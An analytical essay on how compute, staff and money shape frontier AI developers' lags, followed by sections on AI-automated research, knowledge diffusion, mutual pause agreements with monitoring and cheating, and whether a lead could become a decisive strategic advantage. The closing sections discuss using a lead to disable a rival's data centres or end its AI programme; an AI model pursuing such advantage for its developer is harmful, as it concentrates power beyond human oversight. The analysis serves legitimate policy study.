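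xAI had bought nearly everything it lacked in about two years, but it never took the lead. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, more than seven times as many as GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored three points higher. A reasoning model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series, released 16 days after Grok 4, scored only two points lower than Grok 4 with about a hundredth of the training compute. Epoch AI labels its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and Alibaba may have saved compute by learning from other companies' models. Even so, the difference is so large that xAI probably got much less out of its chips than its rivals did.

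xAI now trails by more than it did in 2025. It had the least compute of the five American developers covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the equivalent of about 615,000 H100s at the end of 2025, so it may simply have been outspent. But SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has begun renting computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1, although either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. If chips were all that xAI lacked, SpaceX would have had a strong reason to keep them. It apparently expects to earn more by letting a rival use them.

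Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, more than five years after OpenAI began. Several of them had worked on GPT-3, so Anthropic had skilled people and good methods from the beginning, but it had little money for compute. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. Claude 3 Opus took the lead in March 2024. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending $433 million on compute every four days.

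Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows a comparison with OpenAI in the years between.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute, 2024 | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Spending on compute, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Compute used at the end of 2024 (in H100s) | 209,000 | 384,000 |
| Compute used at the end of 2025 (in H100s) | 1.19 million | 1.74 million |

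The compute figures are rough. The 2025 figure for Anthropic relies partly on a leaked memo from OpenAI to its investors, and OpenAI had an interest in how they saw its rival.

Anthropic had roughly half to two-thirds of OpenAI's compute, but led for a total of four months in 2024. It then trailed until June 2026, usually by two to five months. Revenue from customers helped it close the gap. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI's.

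Anthropic made a leading model before it got most of its compute, which it obtained partly because people wanted to buy its models. Comparing compute and scores in 2026 alone would therefore overstate how much compute contributed to its success.

### Meta and Mistral

Meta fell behind despite having enough chips and money. It trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s, and in July 2024 that model was about a month behind the frontier. Later that year Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for its next models, but Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, was seven months behind. It scored four points lower than a DeepSeek model released two weeks earlier that took only 1.5 times as much compute to train.

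Epoch AI estimates that training Maverick took 2.2 × 10²⁴ calculations. Running at 40% of their top speed for 16-bit calculations, Meta's 100,000 chips could do that work in about 15 hours. This excludes experiments and the training of Behemoth, a much larger model that Meta used to teach Maverick but did not release. Including them would only strengthen the case that Meta had the chips to do better, so the fault probably lay in its methods, its people or the way it organised them.

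Meta responded by spending $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and by hiring researchers from its rivals. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the new team "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, a year after Llama 4, and by then its gap to the frontier had fallen from 12 points to 6.

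The new staff may not account for all of the recovery, since Meta's stock of working chips also more than doubled during 2025. The recovery later slowed, and in August Muse Spark 1.2 was six months behind, roughly level with xAI. A very rich company was therefore able to spend its way back into contention within a year, but it has not yet taken the lead.

Former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers founded the French company Mistral in 2023. Like Anthropic's founders, they already knew the methods, and in July 2024 Mistral's best model was only about three months behind the frontier. By April 2026 it was 16 months behind. Mistral had gained about 8.5 points a year while the frontier gained 14.

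Money is the most likely explanation. Mistral's largest funding round up to the end of 2025 raised €1.7 billion. Anthropic's expenses in 2025 alone were about $9.7 billion, according to Epoch AI. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) describes a 13,800-chip Mistral site in France that went live in 2026. If each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, the site has the equivalent of about 35,000 H100s, or 6% of xAI's total at the end of 2025. Mistral also rents chips elsewhere, so its own total is larger.

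The 16-month figure may exaggerate Mistral's weakness. Epoch AI's table leaves out some of Mistral's models, and Medium 3.5 is not from the company's largest line. Mistral also sells to European companies and governments that want a European supplier, and they may not need the most capable model. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out four days before Medium 3.5, scored almost seven points higher. Mistral thus ended up further behind than DeepSeek, even though Mistral could legally buy any chip and DeepSeek was under export controls.

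### Whether compute is enough

The delay formula used earlier can help test how much of a developer's lag compute explains. The next table compares four developers with OpenAI, which had the most compute at the end of 2025, and assumes that effective compute grows 13-fold a year. The last column gives the lag, at release, of each developer's highest-scoring model up to mid-August 2026.

| Developer | OpenAI's advantage in compute | Lag the formula predicts | Measured lag |
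|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.1 to 1 | Under 1 month | 5 months |
| Anthropic | 1.5 to 1 | 2 months | None |
| Meta | 1.75 to 1 | 3 months | 6 months |
| xAI | 2.8 to 1 | 5 months | 6 months |

The formula does poorly for three of the four companies. Google's result partly reflects its product choices, because its highest-scoring model came from its smaller and cheaper Flash line. The compute figures are also uncertain, especially for Google and Meta, which use many of their chips for advertising and other business. Still, even the largest advantage in the table should be worth only five months, which differences in methods and staff can easily outweigh.

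A larger shortage of compute is harder to overcome. If the French site were all the compute Mistral had, OpenAI's advantage would be about 50 to 1, and the formula would predict a lag of 18 months, close to the measured 16. The match is partly coincidence, because Mistral has other chips and the site opened too late to train Medium 3.5.

Nvidia is the clearest sign that chips alone are not enough. It designs most of the world's AI chips, yet its Nemotron 3 Ultra model was 14 months behind the frontier in June 2026. Nvidia makes models largely to encourage use of its chips and has never fully committed to leading, so its lag does not show whether a determined attempt would succeed.

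Leading does seem to require some minimum amount of compute. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the only companies to have led since GPT-4's release, also had the most compute at the end of 2025. The minimum may be well below what the best-supplied company has, since Anthropic led in 2024 with much less compute than OpenAI, but the cases here don't show what it is.

These four companies are also survivors. Of the 16 developers in Epoch AI's table that released models in 2023, only seven have a 2026 model in it. Some of the other nine, such as Microsoft and Salesforce, are thriving businesses that the index no longer covers or that stopped competing at this level. Others ran short of money or found a buyer. Inflection AI, which is not in the table, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 to buy a large number of Nvidia chips. Nine months later, Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff.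 An investor in 2023 could hardly have told Inflection from xAI by their plans, so judging by xAI alone would overstate what a late start with plenty of money usually achieves.

### When money cannot buy the input

A shortage mostly raises these companies' costs. Anthropic ran short of compute in 2026 and paid extra to get more immediately. The investment research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter, including $5 billion for more expensive short-term capacity. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, but the company could absorb the cost and continue to expand.

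A chip shortage delays a Chinese developer such as Zhipu, because the company can't buy a large cluster of the newest chips in China at any price. It also can't fully copy Meta's recovery, since Meta already had the chips and could hire the people who knew how to use them.

Despite this disadvantage, the best Chinese developer was roughly level with some well-equipped American ones. Epoch AI's September scores put Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 157.3, slightly above xAI's Grok 4.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, although the differences are within the margin of error. Moonshot almost certainly has far less compute than xAI or Meta. The comparison somewhat favors China, because Kimi K3 is the best result from half a dozen serious Chinese developers, while xAI and Meta are single companies. Distillation may also have helped Moonshot. But if export controls had been the main difference between strong and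 weak developers in the summer of 2026, xAI and Meta should have been well ahead of Moonshot.

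## Whether a lead grows once AI does the research

AI developers increasingly use their own models to write code and run experiments. If better models speed up research, the developer with the best model should improve fastest, and a small lead could grow without any further advantage in money or chips. The older economic models of races omit this possibility.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, which would cause an "intelligence explosion". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a project that was ahead when this happened might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to take control of the world. Dario Amodei has made a milder claim, that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, *Will Compute Bottlenecks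 Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025).

A short lead becomes decisive only if several conditions all hold. AI must speed up research a good deal, and each improvement must speed up the next by more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. The leader must have more or better AI workers than the follower and keep most of their discoveries to itself. It must also be able to turn a better model into power over others before the follower has an equally good one.

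### A constant lag and a growing gap

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader, and both progress at the same rate. The leader then builds a model that doubles its research speed, and the follower reaches the same point six months later. In those six months the leader makes 12 months of progress at the old rate, so its lead grows from six months of progress to 12, even though the follower still reaches each level six months after the leader.

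With more thresholds, the gap keeps growing. In the table, research speed doubles again after every 12 ordinary months of progress.

| Months since the leader's first threshold | Leader's progress (ordinary months) | Follower's progress | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 | 6 months |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 6 months |
| 9 | 24 | 6 | 18 | 6 months |
| 10.5 | 36 | 9 | 27 | 6 months |

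The gap in capability grows even though the follower remains six months behind, because the leader now makes far more progress in six months than it used to.

By the twelfth month the leader's progress would be infinite, which can't happen. A shortage of chips or of further improvements would slow the leader before then. If the leader hit a ceiling, the follower would reach the same ceiling six months later, and the gap would close about as quickly as it had opened.

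### Whether progress can feed on itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep getting faster even if developers added no more people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In a simplified version of their model, it happens if

r × s × c > 1

Here r is the percentage by which 1% more research effort eventually raises the efficiency of training methods. It is low if ideas quickly get harder to find. The variable s is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and c is the number of ECI points a model gains when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7.

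Cunningham and colleagues take r to be about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They take c to be about 6.5. With these values, the condition holds if each ECI point adds at least 15% to research effort. Put another way, doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and the next doubling will take less time if those points more than double research productivity.

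So far the effect seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If the 16 points caused all of that gain, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably much too high. If the gain were twofold, each point would have added about 4%.

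The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency has grown tenfold a year if every stage of training is counted. If research effort still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the 9% that the staff's estimate implies. But effort may recently have grown much faster than that, which would raise the threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

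The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest models may add more per point than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is probably not self-reinforcing yet but could become so soon.

Even if AI speeds up research, the acceleration might be brief. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Total compute falls by only 49.5%, and making that step even more efficient would save almost nothing more. AI may also improve fastest at tasks with easily checked answers, such as coding and mathematics. A leader could then pull far ahead in those fields while staying close to its rivals in others.

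### Whether AI workers can replace experiments

Even a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how serious this problem is, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

Their basic model gave an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. Their other model assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and it gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments. They consider an explosion driven by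 software alone implausible if the elasticity is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu's study leaves the question open because it had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no direct figures for research compute over time. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs only 10%. A constant error in the assumed ratio would have little effect on the results, but they could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over the years.

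Between these extremes, the benefit depends on how much of the work is mental. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates this share for research in general from labour's share of research spending, about 70%. With that share and an elasticity of 1, ten times as much mental work gives five times as much research effort. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries were only about a third of the cost of training AI models. With a share of one third, ten times as much mental work would little more than double research effort.

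None of these cases is good for a developer short of chips. If nothing can replace experiments, the leader's larger stock of compute remains an advantage. If AI workers can replace experiments, the leader has the chips to run more of those workers, and its models are probably better. Automation would also make skilled people less important, and they are one of the few inputs Chinese developers have in abundance. Epoch AI therefore thinks the gap in capability could widen even if the ratio of compute stayed the same, although in April 2026 it described the gains so far as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing".

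Human skill will matter as long as some of the work needs people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes progress that gets more AI research out of each chip from progress that reduces the share of tasks only humans can do. The second kind matters because the tasks depend on one another. If people still have to do a tenth of the work and AI finishes the rest instantly, research can go at most ten times as fast. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

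### What developers reported in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude led or collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work, but never worked fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents ran at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

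Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls this the clearest sign yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. Claude's share of the work doesn't show how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Its help with the remaining work would increase the speedup, and the time people spent supervising it would reduce it.

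Other measures show rapid improvement in the skills that research requires. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published study from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the test 15 months later. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries.

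Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5 that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research staff. The model also fell short of the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

A large acceleration should eventually make models improve faster. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026, the highest ECI score rose 15 points a year, hardly faster than the average of 14 since September 2024. AI's help may have made up for other parts of the work getting harder, but it had not visibly sped up progress at the frontier by June 2026. Models released later will be a better test, because most of the rise in Claude's share of the work came after February.

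### How much leaks matter

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower during the period when AI takes over research. Capability runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower improves at a speed of

own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)

The second term is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. It closes a share δ of the gap each month. A developer's own research speeds up with the square root of its compute and with the ability of its current model. A model at level 1 does research ten times as fast as one at level 0. Both sides' compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the leader gets from level 0 to level 1 in 18 months and covers the second half of that distance in the last three.

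Without diffusion, a follower can stay exactly six months behind only if it has 0.71 of the leader's research capacity, which is what the leader had six months earlier. Capacity scales with the square root of compute, so the follower needs half the leader's compute. These figures do not depend on how strongly AI speeds up research, because both sides have equally good AI workers at any given level of capability. In this model, the feedback widens the gap in capability but does not by itself lengthen the lag.

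The table applies Gan's equations to three followers that start six months behind the leader. A follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would have a quarter of the leader's research capacity, and without diffusion its lag would grow towards 24 months.

| Months | Leader | Half the compute, no diffusion | A sixteenth of the compute, no diffusion | 1.7% of the compute, with diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
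| 0 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The last column shows Gan's main case, in which diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and initially provides 81% of the follower's progress. This follower ends up slightly ahead of one that has about 30 times as much compute but learns nothing from the leader. It still ends up far behind the leader, because the leader speeds up faster than its knowledge can spread.

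Gan did not measure the diffusion rate but chose it to match a judgement by AI Futures Project that a follower about six months behind would need a year to catch a leader that stopped completely. In a simpler version of the model, diffusion would account for 94% of the same follower's progress if it were four months behind, and 58% if it were eight months behind. Gan's follower also does less research of its own than the Chinese laboratories probably do. It would do about twice as much research if it had a sixteenth of the leader's compute.

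Assuming a constant rate of diffusion may also overstate how much a follower can learn from the leader once it falls far behind. Such a follower might no longer understand what it was copying, if Cohen and Levinthal are right. The rate could also fall if AI agents made most discoveries inside the leader's data centres, because fewer people would learn of them and take them to other employers. However, the leader's model would also be its best researcher, so anyone who stole the model would gain that research ability.

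### Why the same gap buys less time

Gan mainly studies an agreement in which both countries pause. A leader that stops alone stays ahead for about twice the original lag, and the Institute for Progress's figures suggest the same for America. A leader would normally use half its compute for research, but one that slows down and uses only 0.86% can still keep the follower from ever passing it, although the follower may end up right behind.

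If both countries pause, the gap in capability stays fixed while their stocks of chips keep growing. A follower that secretly broke the agreement later in the pause would therefore catch up faster. It would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. The leader would have less time to detect the cheating and respond.

Gan then asks whether enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost the countries more than they gain from the pause. With the values he chose, the agreement can hold for almost 19 months. It lasts about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, and can't start at all if monitoring costs twice as much. He invented the payoffs for illustration, so these figures aren't forecasts. The shrinking warning time depends only on the part of the model that describes research, and it would occur in any pause that let compute keep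 growing.

An agreement is harder to sustain when the follower is better equipped, so a leader that wants to stop safely can deal much more easily with a rival that is short of chips. A follower six months behind, with as much compute as the leader, could catch a paused leader in 4.4 months even without diffusion.

### Using the leader's own models

Developers sell access to their models, so a follower can use the leader's model for its own research. The argument for a growing lead assumes instead that the follower has to build its own AI researchers. Using the leader's model this way is separate from distillation, because the follower doesn't need to train on the model's answers.

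In the earlier example, the follower waited six months for a model that doubled its research speed. The table shows what happens if the follower can rent the leader's model sooner and that model also doubles its research speed.

| When the follower gets access | Gap, in ordinary months | Lag once both are working faster |
|---|---|---|
| On the day the leader does | 6 | 3 months |
| Two months later | 8 | 4 months |
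| Six months later | 12 | 6 months |

With immediate access, the gap in capability stays the same but the lag halves, because the follower covers the same distance twice as fast. A rented model also runs on its supplier's chips, so the follower doesn't need its own hardware to run AI workers. It would still need its own compute for experiments and training, which might keep it from working as fast as the leader.

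The leader can prevent this by keeping its best models to itself, and Anthropic has already restricted some of its own. R&D World reports that the company withheld Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's safety document for that model's successor, *Claude Fable 5*, describes safeguards on "frontier LLM development" that switch the user to an Opus model, and these seem designed to deny outsiders Fable's full help in building competing systems. On one test of professional tasks, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Fable 5 at 1,818 and Opus 4.8 at 1,638, which implies that judges would prefer Fable's work about 74% of the time. A user limited to Opus would lose that advantage but still have a very capable assistant.

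One company can't keep much capability from followers by withholding its model if its rivals keep selling theirs. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 two weeks after Anthropic published its report on Mythos Preview. In R&D World's comparison, the two models were nearly level on a set of hard science questions and on one test of computer tasks, though Mythos Preview was stronger elsewhere. Withholding works better against a follower if all the leading developers do it, or if their government makes them.

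Keeping the model private also costs the leader sales that could have paid for more chips. A developer with rich backers could more easily afford to lose those sales, especially if it expected the private model to pay off within months.

### From a better model to a decisive advantage

A very large gap in capability gives the leader power only if it can use its better model before the follower has one as good. If the follower stays six months behind, the leader has six months to do this, however large the gap in capability is. In that time, it would have to achieve something the follower couldn't undo after reaching the same level, such as disabling the follower's data centres or making its weapons useless.

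A six-month lead could be enough with stronger AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that automated research will produce a century of technological progress in a decade, followed by a rapid expansion of industry. It also says that new technology could lag behind the research by a few years. If both sides faced such delays, the leader would have a very strong research programme for months before it had anything to use against a rival, and the follower's programme would be close behind.

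Gan's estimate of the risk depends heavily on whether the first country to reach level 1 ends the danger from the other country's AI. In his main case it does, perhaps by intervening, and a two-year pause by both countries then leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe. If the follower instead carries on to level 1, the chance is 79%. Gan describes the intervention as an assumption and does not model how a country would carry it out.

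The leader's own institutions might also hold it back. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A government might be slow to trust a new system with military decisions, or unwilling to attack a nuclear-armed rival on the system's advice. American leaders showed similar restraint during their atomic monopoly, even though it gave them far longer to act than a six-month lead would.
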